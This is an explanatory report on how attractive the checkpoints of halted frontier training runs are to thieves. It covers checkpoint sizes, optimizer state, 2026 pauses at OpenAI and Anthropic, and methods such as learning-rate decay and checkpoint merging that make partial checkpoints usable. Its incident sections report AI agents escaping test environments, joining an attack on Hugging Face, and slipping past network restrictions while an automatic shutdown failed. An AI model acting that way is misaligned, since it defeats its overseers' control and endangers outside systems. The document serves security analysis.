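# Checkpoints from a halted frontier training run as targets for theft

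## What does a training run leave behind when it is stopped?

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A developer can halt the run early, for safety or other reasons. One argument for doing so is that if the run stops before the dangerous model is finished, a thief who breaks into the developer's systems will find nothing worth stealing. Whether that is true depends on what is on the developer's disks when training stops.

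Safety researchers have made a related point about finished models. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares public deployment, internal use and training. A developer can end misuse by outside customers by taking the model off public service, and can end the risks of internal use by no longer using it. Training is harder to reverse, because once the model exists someone can steal it, even if the developer never trains it further. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, likewise observes that models a company judges too dangerous to release still exist inside the lab.

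Even if the danger begins once a model is trained, a developer who stops sooner hasn't necessarily avoided it, because it isn't obvious that a fairly sharp line separates trained models from untrained ones. METR did not conclude that stopping sooner avoids the danger. Its advice was to secure model weights before developing stronger models.

### Weights and the stages that produce them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the program combines with its input. Everything the model has learned is in the weights. Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series on AI and national security, calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone with that file, the program and enough suitable chips can run the model.

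The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the training code measures the error and calculates what small change to each weight would reduce it. The list of these changes is called the gradient. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, in several stages with different data and goals.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a convenient example because it has 1.02 trillion weights, close to a round trillion. It uses 42 billion of them for any one token (a word fragment, or its equivalent in images and sound). *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, describes pretraining as the first stage, covering 30 trillion tokens, 27 trillion of them text only. In pretraining, a model picks up language and a great deal of knowledge by learning to predict what comes next, but it does not yet behave much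 like an assistant.

Mid-training came next. It used a selected mixture of data that included many records of AI agents doing coding and research tasks, and it ended with documents of up to a million tokens. The name refers to a stage, not the middle of the run, and developers draw its boundaries differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a 120-billion-parameter model from the chip company Nvidia, describes a similar shift to high-quality data for the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens, but counts it as the second phase of pretraining.

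Everything after that is post-training. Xiaomi first fine-tuned the model briefly on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training code adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts score. Each RL step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, and processed roughly 3 billion tokens. The stage cost $2.6 million for the Pro model, whose score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the stage.

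Post-training also includes safety training, the best-known part of which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. METR calls a model "helpful-only" if its developer trained it to do what users ask, without refusal training or other safeguards. Developers often mix safety training into the rest of post-training, but a run that stops early will usually still miss some or all of it. The missing refusals do not make the model less useful to a thief.

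### Why large runs save their state so often

The chips in a large training run, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), work in lockstep, so one broken part can stop all of them. Without a saved copy, the developer would have to start again from random weights. The developer therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, usually with whatever else is needed to resume training.

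Breakdowns are routine in large training runs. Meta's Llama 3 run, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 419 of them were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta's later experience looks similar per machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a pretraining job on about 32,000 GPUs, which is about nine a day at the usual eight GPUs per server. Hardware caused 78% of these interruptions. The same team expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

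How often to save is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a save pauses the run for a time δ, and unexpected failures come on average a time M apart. Saving at intervals of T then costs a fraction δ/T of the run in pauses. It also costs about T/(2M) in lost work, since a failure falls on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when

T = √(2δM)

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this formula to Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters that trained on 480 GPUs. A save took about 18 seconds and failures came about 56 hours apart, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 2.2 hours during pretraining and lost about 2.2% of the run to pauses and repeated work. Nearly all of that loss was repeated work, so saving more often would probably have reduced it. Larger clusters do save more often. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes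 as typical for Meta and for ByteDance's MegaScale system, and Salpekar and colleagues describe a setup that writes to disk every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or roughly every 33 minutes.

Switching off the cluster erases the copies of the model held in memory but not those on disk. In Meta's 100,000-GPU design, machines recovering from a fault fetch the current state from the memory of healthy machines, and the copies on disk are for restarting the whole system. Even an abrupt halt should therefore leave a version of the model at most an hour or two old, and operators can save the current version before a planned halt.

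A halted run will probably leave many older checkpoints as well. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each over 55 days, while the storage in use grew from 450 to 963 TB, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. That growth equals about 400 saves, so the operators seem to have kept most of them. Older checkpoints are useful when a fault is found late. Meta's team traced 37 interruptions to corrupted arithmetic on seven machines, and the search for a cause took hours to days. A checkpoint saved after such a fault may contain the damage, in which case the developer has to return to an earlier one. Developers would not keep every checkpoint of a much larger model, because 523 full saves of a trillion-parameter model would fill more than 7,000 TB, about three times the capacity of the Solar Open storage system.

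### What a checkpoint contains and how large it is

The weights are the smaller part of a full checkpoint. Most of the rest is optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps in order to decide the next update. The standard algorithm is Adam (or AdamW, a close variant), which keeps two averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient for a weight w, each step does the following, leaving out a small correction for the first steps:

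- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is an average of recent gradients, which smooths out noise from single batches. The average of their squares, v, shrinks the step for weights whose gradients are large or erratic. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients fade from these averages. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and η is the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the updates. Developers change η on a schedule during the run, generally lowering it towards the end.

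There is also a second copy of the weights. Chips do most of the arithmetic of training in a 2-byte format, which is fast but keeps only two or three significant digits. A single update is often too small to register in it. The optimizer therefore adds up the changes in a 4-byte master copy and rounds it to 2 bytes for each step. Han and colleagues add the pieces up to 14 bytes per parameter, which makes the sizes for a model of one trillion parameters easy to work out:

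| Part of the checkpoint | What it is for | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model; most of the arithmetic in training | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | Adding up very small updates | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | Direction of the next update | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | Size of the next update | 4 | 4 TB |
| Schedule, data position, random seeds | Resuming at exactly the same point | almost none | negligible |
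| Total | | 14 | 14 TB |

The total is seven times the size of the weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, gives the same ratio as a minimum. Solar Open comes close, at 1,295 GB per save, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. It may fall short of the full 14 bytes because a developer can leave out the 2-byte weights, which are only a rounded copy of the master weights.

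The components in the last row take up little space but help a stopped run resume correctly. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) lists random-number states and schedulers among the small items that each process saves alongside its share of the optimizer state. At Meta, the record of the data position is so small that the system writes it after every step, which lets a restarted run use each batch exactly once. Someone who only wants to run the model needs neither these small items nor the optimizer state, but losing the small items might matter to someone who wants to continue the training, though how much is a separate question.

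The training state is seven times as large as the weights in the most common setup, but several recent models depart from that ratio. Some have weights stored at lower precision. Nvidia, for example, published Nemotron 3 Super in an 8-bit version as well as a 16-bit one. At 8 bits, a trillion weights fit in 1 TB, so the 14 TB training state is fourteen times as large as the file needed to run the model.

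The optimizer state can also be made smaller. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's averages in 16 bits and gives the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as its example. This cuts the two averages from 8 bytes per parameter to 4 and brings the total for a trillion parameters to 10 TB, five times the size of the weights.

An optimizer with a single average has the same effect. Muon, which has spread quickly since 2024, keeps an average of the gradients but not of their squares. With 4 bytes for that average, the total is again about 10 TB. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the language model's weight matrices. DeepSeek chose a similar single-average method for a new group of parameters, where Adam would have enlarged the optimizer state considerably. Muon rarely replaces Adam everywhere. *DeepSeek-V4*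 (2026) lists several smaller components that stayed with AdamW, so real ratios fall between those of the two optimizers. Muon has nonetheless been used on the largest models, including in trillion-parameter pretraining by the Chinese company behind Kimi, as *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also compresses the averages to 8 bits, which together with its other savings cuts checkpoint size by more than half.

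These methods are meant to save memory and money, but they also make a complete training state easier to store and copy. The model weights, which matter most to a thief, already took up less space than the rest of the training state.

### What remains besides the checkpoints

The prepared data can take up more room than any single checkpoint. If each token occupies 4 bytes, the 27 trillion text tokens of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's pretraining fill about 108 TB. The raw data is larger still. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models of the Chinese company Ant Group, mentions petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of datasets and checkpoint backups, which the company keeps synchronised between clusters. Much of the raw text came from public sources that a thief could download openly, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages, but preparing it took Ant considerable work. Its staff extracted the text,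 removed duplicates and toxic content, and sorted the rest with more than 300 quality measures. They also tested new datasets on smaller models before using them in the large one, so the final mixture reflects the results of many experiments.

For RL, the developer needs tasks, software environments in which the model can attempt them, and graders that score the attempts. A grader can be a program that runs tests on the model's code or another large model. Nvidia released its RL environments as a dataset separate from Nemotron 3 Super, and also released a grading model with 235 billion parameters, about twice the size of the model it helped to train. In Xiaomi's run, the graders compared attempts that had all passed the tests and gave more credit to the better ones. These graders used 12.7% of the computing for the Pro model's RL. The developer or somebody else could reuse these assets to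 train another model.

A stopped run also leaves behind the code that prepares the data, spreads the model over thousands of chips and runs the training, along with configuration files and logs. The code is needed to resume the run as it was. The logs record how the error fell, which settings the developer tried and where things went wrong. They can be very large. Ant's monitoring tool writes about 1.5 MB per chip per step even after a 90% reduction, which would be 15 GB per step on 10,000 chips. Most of this is useful only to engineers tracing a fault, but a summary of what worked and what failed might fit in a few pages. Situational Awareness lists such "algorithmic secrets" alongside the weights as the two key assets to protect, and argues that protecting the secrets is more urgent.

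### Four points at which a run can stop

How much of this exists depends on when the developer stops. The earliest it can stop is before pretraining begins, as Anthropic did in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No weights of the new model exist at this point, so the claim that there is nothing to steal comes closest to being true. However, the data, the code and perhaps the RL tasks may be ready, and the weights of the developer's existing models are still on its servers.

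A run stopped partway through pretraining leaves a series of checkpoints with the full training state. The newest checkpoint is a model that has seen part of its planned data and has had no mid-training or RL, and its learning rate is usually still fairly high. People who picture an unfinished model as useless seem to have this case in mind.

Stopping between stages is different because one stage is complete. Developers already treat the results as products. Nvidia published the base model of Nemotron 3 Super, the state before post-training, alongside the finished model. The boundary is also a natural place to change methods. Xiaomi switched the optimizer for most of MiMo-V2.6's weight matrices from AdamW to a variant of Muon when mid-training began. A developer that pauses between stages interrupts no schedule and wastes no work.

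Partway through RL, the developer has nearly everything on disk. Pretraining and mid-training are complete, the tasks and graders are in use, and each new checkpoint can already do some of the work the model is being trained for. The saved data can also include half-finished attempts at tasks. Xiaomi's system, for example, sets long attempts aside when a batch is full and resumes them in the next round. If the run stops at this point, a thief misses only the gains that the remaining RL steps would have brought.

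## Which frontier runs have been paused, and at what stage?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed frontier training four times between July and November 2026. Three pauses affected reinforcement learning, by which point a developer already has a complete pretrained model on disk. The fourth came before pretraining began, so as far as is publicly known, none interrupted a pretraining run.

| Developer | When | What stopped | Stage |
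|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks from late July; one large run held until 28 August | RL on models meant for release | Partway through RL, or just before it for the large run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Partway through RL |
| OpenAI | About 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | RL, as far as is known |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model | Before pretraining |

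RL runs were paused so often because in RL, unlike in pretraining, a model often acts as an agent that runs code and uses tools. The first three pauses all followed incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. The developers were therefore mostly worried about models escaping, and their public accounts discuss that much more than theft.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

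In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training for two weeks starting late that month.

OpenAI described the pause publicly on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be unusually good at hacking. For two weeks it had done no RL on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

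The pause was partial. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but OpenAI's own posts describe a pause in "certain frontier training", and neither post mentions stopping a pretraining run. Immediately after the incident, the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one and let some resume sooner than others.

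OpenAI did not list what it had on disk, but one can infer most of it because the models were already in RL. It would have had the pretrained weights, the tasks and graders, and almost certainly recent checkpoints with their optimizer state. The weights also stayed in use during the pause, since smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and evaluating a model requires a working copy of its weights on running machines.

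According to the August post, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code written by models, cut risky workloads off from the internet and reduced the number of standing access rights. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Some of these measures should hinder a human intruder too. But the post doesn't mention stored checkpoints, including where OpenAI keeps them, who can read them, or whether it deleted any. Arkolith's *OpenAI Pauses Astra Work After Cyber Risk Test*, a secondary source, comes closest. It summarizes another August update and lists "stronger model-weight protections" and encryption without further detail.

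### Had the largest run begun?

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the run had started before it was paused. On 18 August the company called it the "largest planned" run and wrote that it "remains on hold", which sounds like a run that had not started. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "held back" certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra, which also suggests they had not started. In the next sentence, however, it wrote that on 28 August "we restarted the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", which, taken literally, means the run had already begun.

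Outside reporting doesn't settle the question. The journalist Alex Heath, who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "a larger frontier run for a future model remains on hold", according to the newsletter thezvi. It is also possible that the two posts refer to different runs, with the largest still waiting in September.

It seems somewhat more likely that the run had begun than that it hadn't. "Restarted" and "previously paused" are hard to explain if it hadn't, whereas "planned" could refer to the intended size of a run already under way. This is an inference from a few words, though, and OpenAI may have been writing loosely.

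Whether or not the run had begun in July, OpenAI had a complete pretrained checkpoint to start from by 28 August at the latest, and a thief could have taken it. If the run had begun in July, a thief could also have taken the optimizer state and whatever the model had gained from the first RL steps.

### What OpenAI knew about Astra, and when

Astra is the most important case here, because OpenAI found signs of dangerous ability in it before release and probably before training was over. On 7 August the company said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Critical is a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

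- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-protected targets.

OpenAI responded by slowing Astra's development and pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for RL and evaluations.

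On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

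Astra's training was apparently unfinished on 7 August. OpenAI had paused "certain training for Astra" for two weeks. If that pause began between 21 and 31 July, it ended between 4 and 14 August, so on the 7th the training had either just resumed or was about to. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that some Astra training met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads were still paused. The post does not distinguish the version of Astra due for release from later ones, so some or all of this training may have been for a successor.

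Neither post identifies the checkpoint OpenAI tested, and the August finding was only that Critical capability could not be excluded, so the model may have become better at hacking between the two dates. But OpenAI describes its work in those weeks as smaller-scale, and the training it singles out taught the model to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions. Neither seems likely to have produced a large jump in hacking ability. A copy of Astra from early August was therefore probably close to Critical capability, if not already there.

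Such a copy may also have had weaker safeguards than the model OpenAI later prepared for release. In the company's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, the later Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, and a checkpoint saved before that training would presumably refuse less. Most of the other safeguards in the September post are not in the weights. OpenAI screens requests with separate classifiers, restricts accounts it considers risky and stops suspicious tasks while they are running, all of which it can do only when it operates the model. The company says its safeguards have to cover two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but does not discuss a thief who runs the model elsewhere.

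### Anthropic's pause in higher-risk environments

In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company's misconfigured test environment allowed internet access. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks.

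A developer can pause some environments without halting a run by removing the risky tasks from the mixture and training on the rest, so it is quite possible that some of Anthropic's RL runs never stopped. By 1 September most of the paused RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents work. It had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

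Anthropic presumably had much the same on disk as OpenAI, including the paused environments. The disclosures about protection mostly concern staff. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers security and safeguard work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. Some of this effort may well have gone into protecting weights, but Mills and Sabin do not report how Anthropic stores unfinished models or who has access to them.

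### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's August measures soon failed. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline used a gap in the network restrictions to reach a public chatbot while working on a research question. The consequences seem to have been minor.

The response also went wrong, which matters for any plan that relies on stopping a run quickly. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had written that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss such a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

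OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Kahn wrote that all inference (running these models) "remains stopped", so the stop began before the announcement, though exactly when is unclear. OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the whole system further. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

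Reports at the time of the pause referred to "training" without specifying a stage. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* later described the resumed work as RL and internal use of the most advanced models. This suggests RL was the stage that stopped, although pretraining may have been paused too.

OpenAI decided not to resume one of the affected runs, which had trained the model that reached the chatbot, and planned a fresh run with improvements to alignment. A fresh RL run would probably start from the same pretrained model or a similar one, since repeating pretraining would be very expensive. If so, OpenAI no longer needed the later checkpoints for training but still needed the earlier ones. It may also have had a reason to keep the later ones, since researchers could study them to find out why the model behaved as it did. No public account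 of the pause covers what happened to them.

For comparison, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A shelved model is at least as attractive to a thief as a checkpoint from a halted run, because most or all of its training is already done.

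On 23 October, OpenAI published its fullest account of the new protections, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It covers offline training environments, several layers of isolation and large-scale tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out. These tests helped OpenAI decide when to resume training, so some very capable models were probably running again before 1 October. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Those flaws were presumably present throughout the first pause, and an outsider might have been able to use some of them too. The post is mainly about containment during training and evaluation, and none of its headings concerns protecting stored checkpoints. OpenAI does acknowledge in it that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training", which is relevant to theft.

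### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four cases in which the model did not yet exist. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

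This is also the only case in which the developer gave the security of its weights as a main reason. A company would be unlikely to hold back its next model to improve security if it thought its current protection was good enough for that model. Better storage security would presumably also help protect Anthropic's existing models.

The new model had no weights to steal yet, though any small trial models did. The run was due to start within weeks, so Anthropic presumably had much of the data and code ready. Smaller-scale research continued, so a thief in January could probably learn more about how to train the next model than a thief in November.

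Whether the delay was a real pause is less certain. Developers don't pretrain flagship models continuously. Between runs they prepare data, test methods on small models and use their chips for RL or for serving customers. Six weeks without a large pretraining run could be an ordinary gap that Anthropic chose to present as caution. The summer staff moves fit this explanation to some extent, because pretraining researchers are easiest to spare for security work when no large run needs them. But the moves would fit equally well if Anthropic had sacrificed pretraining progress to put security first.

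Anthropic says it postponed the start of the run. A delay of at least six weeks that ends in January means the run would otherwise have begun by about 20 December. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it down instead.

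An original schedule, or a record of chips reserved for the run, would be better evidence than either the suspicion or the company's general record. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who may be able to check. Whether the gap was ordinary makes no difference to the risk of theft, because the new weights did not exist either way. It matters more for predicting what Anthropic would do later in a run. A company loses much less by putting off a run that has not started than by abandoning one after months of computing, so the November decision is only weak evidence that Anthropic would abandon a run at that stage.

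## How capable is a checkpoint taken partway through pretraining?

None of the 2026 pauses seems to have interrupted a pretraining run, so evidence about partly trained models has to come from open research, mostly on smaller models. A model gets close to its finished version surprisingly early on broad measures, especially after a correction for the learning rate that takes little compute. It can stay far behind on some skills, including mathematics and coding, until the last few percent of training, because developers save much of the relevant data for the end.

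### What the loss formula implies

Developers track pretraining mainly through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers report the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²).

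In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of a training run.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
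- E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the team fitted, along with E, to its training runs.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term comes to 0.083 and its data term to 0.163, for a loss of about 1.937. Stopping the run early changes only the data term:

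| Share of the data | Tokens | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 trillion | 0.311 | 2.084 |
| 50% | 0.70 trillion | 0.198 | 1.972 |
| 80% | 1.12 trillion | 0.174 | 1.947 |
| 100% | 1.40 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 |

A model that assigns equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.4. Training lowers the loss by more than 8 from there, and the second half of the data accounts for only 0.035 of that drop, so it appears to add almost nothing.

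Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in model size, so that impression is too strong. By the same formula, a model trained on all 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 25 billion weights to match the halfway loss of 1.972, and about 49 billion to match the loss at 80% of the data. By this measure, stopping Chinchilla halfway would have left something like a complete model a third its size. Such a model would be significantly worse than the finished Chinchilla but would still have considerable capability.

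Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula's constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. With their values, the loss gap between half and full data is about 0.022, compared with 0.035 under the original constants. Developers also now train well past Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight. Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion weights, was trained on about 170 tokens per weight in pretraining alone. The longer a run continues, the less each additional token lowers the loss.

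More importantly, the formula describes completed runs. Its prediction for 0.7 trillion tokens applies to a model whose developer planned for that many tokens from the start and lowered the learning rate accordingly. A checkpoint from the middle of a run planned for 1.4 trillion tokens has trained on as much data, but its learning rate is still higher, so its loss will be higher than the formula predicts.

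### Why a raw checkpoint looks worse than it is

A high learning rate produces large updates, which move the weights quickly in a useful direction but also overshoot. It is as if the weights were travelling down a long valley while swinging from one slope to the other, so at any given moment they are probably some way up one side. Smaller updates towards the end of the run let them settle near the bottom, and the loss drops noticeably.

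How much of this drop a checkpoint has missed depends on the learning rate schedule. Many developers lower the rate gradually along half a cosine wave. If the final rate is 10% of the peak, the rate is at 55% of the peak halfway through the run and about 19% after four fifths of it. Others hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a final phase. Nvidia kept the rate for *Nemotron 3 Super* at its peak until 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it to a hundredth of the peak over the last 5 trillion, so a checkpoint from the 80% mark has had no decay.

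Olmo 3 32B lost little by stopping early. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a cosine learning-rate schedule planned for 5.93 trillion tokens, which the team cut off at 5.5 trillion, about 93% of the way through. By then the learning rate had fallen to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, close to the planned minimum of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the run missed almost none of the decay. The team then went straight on to mid-training.

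Stopping much earlier reduces capability more. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion weights on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. On a set of common-sense and science tests, the checkpoints scored only slightly lower, at 46.07% against 46.43% after 20 billion tokens and 49.06% against 49.38% after 40 billion.

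The gap was wider after the researchers fine-tuned all the models in the same way and tested them on the easiest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With 16 attempts per problem, the models from complete runs solved about 18%, while the checkpoints solved 11.4% and 9.4%. These are tiny models with low scores, and the checkpoints came from the first quarter of their run, when the learning rate was presumably still near its peak, so this is close to a worst case. But the result suggests that a small difference on general tests can accompany a larger difference in what models can do after further training.

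### What a short decay recovers

Someone who can continue training a raw checkpoint can largely overcome this handicap by training it a little longer while lowering the learning rate. The resulting model is close to what a complete shorter run would have produced.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) wanted to run ten experiments on training data within a single training run, and needed an unmodified model for comparison. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights from the same institute, and lowered its learning rate to zero over 10,000 more steps. The checkpoint had seen about 189 billion tokens, less than 5% of the 4 trillion in the original run, and it saw another 21 billion during those steps. The resulting model averaged 43.0% on 16 benchmarks, against 45.8% for the model trained on all 4 trillion.

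A twentieth of the training gave 94% of the average score, but this overstates how close the two models are, because both did little better than guessing on several of the tests. They scored 27.8% and 26.9% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, and 2.4% and 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These near-ties pull the averages together. The gap was larger on tests where the models had some ability, such as a trivia test on which they scored 41.4% and 50.0%.

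The model is also very small for the amount of data. Even 210 billion tokens is about 140 per weight, seven times the Chinchilla ratio, and a model this size may not have the capacity to learn much more. The result is good evidence that a short decay makes an early checkpoint usable, but only weak evidence that a frontier model would be nearly finished after 5% of its run.

### Merging checkpoints instead

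Checkpoint merging needs no further training at all. It averages the weights of several checkpoints from one run, each weight with its counterparts.

To see why this resembles decay, start from a checkpoint θ₀ and call the changes up to each of the next three saves g₁, g₂ and g₃. The three later checkpoints are θ₀ − g₁, θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ and θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃. The plain average of all four is

θ₀ − (¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃)

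The merged model thus contains the later changes at reduced size, as if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other schedules and derives the merging weights that match any steadily falling learning rate. The match is only approximate, because under a real decay the model's weights would have followed a different path, with different gradients.

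Merging checkpoints taken before the learning rate decays works well. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team merged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of several models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, merging raised the score of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6. The team also split one run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, one with learning-rate decay and one without. Merged checkpoints from the branch without decay did better than the decayed model at first and about as well later.

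Merging checkpoints by averaging their weights can make a model worse very early in a run. This happened with ByteDance's 13-billion-weight model after 204 billion tokens, when its weights were still changing quickly and the averaged checkpoints were 16 or 32 billion tokens apart.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group tested checkpoint merging on a model with 16.3 billion weights that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained it on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The model averaged 62.7 across their benchmarks with ordinary learning-rate decay and 64.0 with merging. In another comparison, a single unmerged checkpoint scored 60.3. Merging two checkpoints from the last 80 billion tokens raised this to 62.8, and merging eight raised it to 63.8, so most of the benefit came from the first extra checkpoint.

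They also applied the method partway through the run, which is closer to the situation after a halt. After 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they merged four checkpoints from the previous 100 billion tokens and compared the result with a real decay over 100 billion tokens. The scores were very similar each time. Combining merging with decay didn't improve the results further, so the two seem to remove the same handicap.

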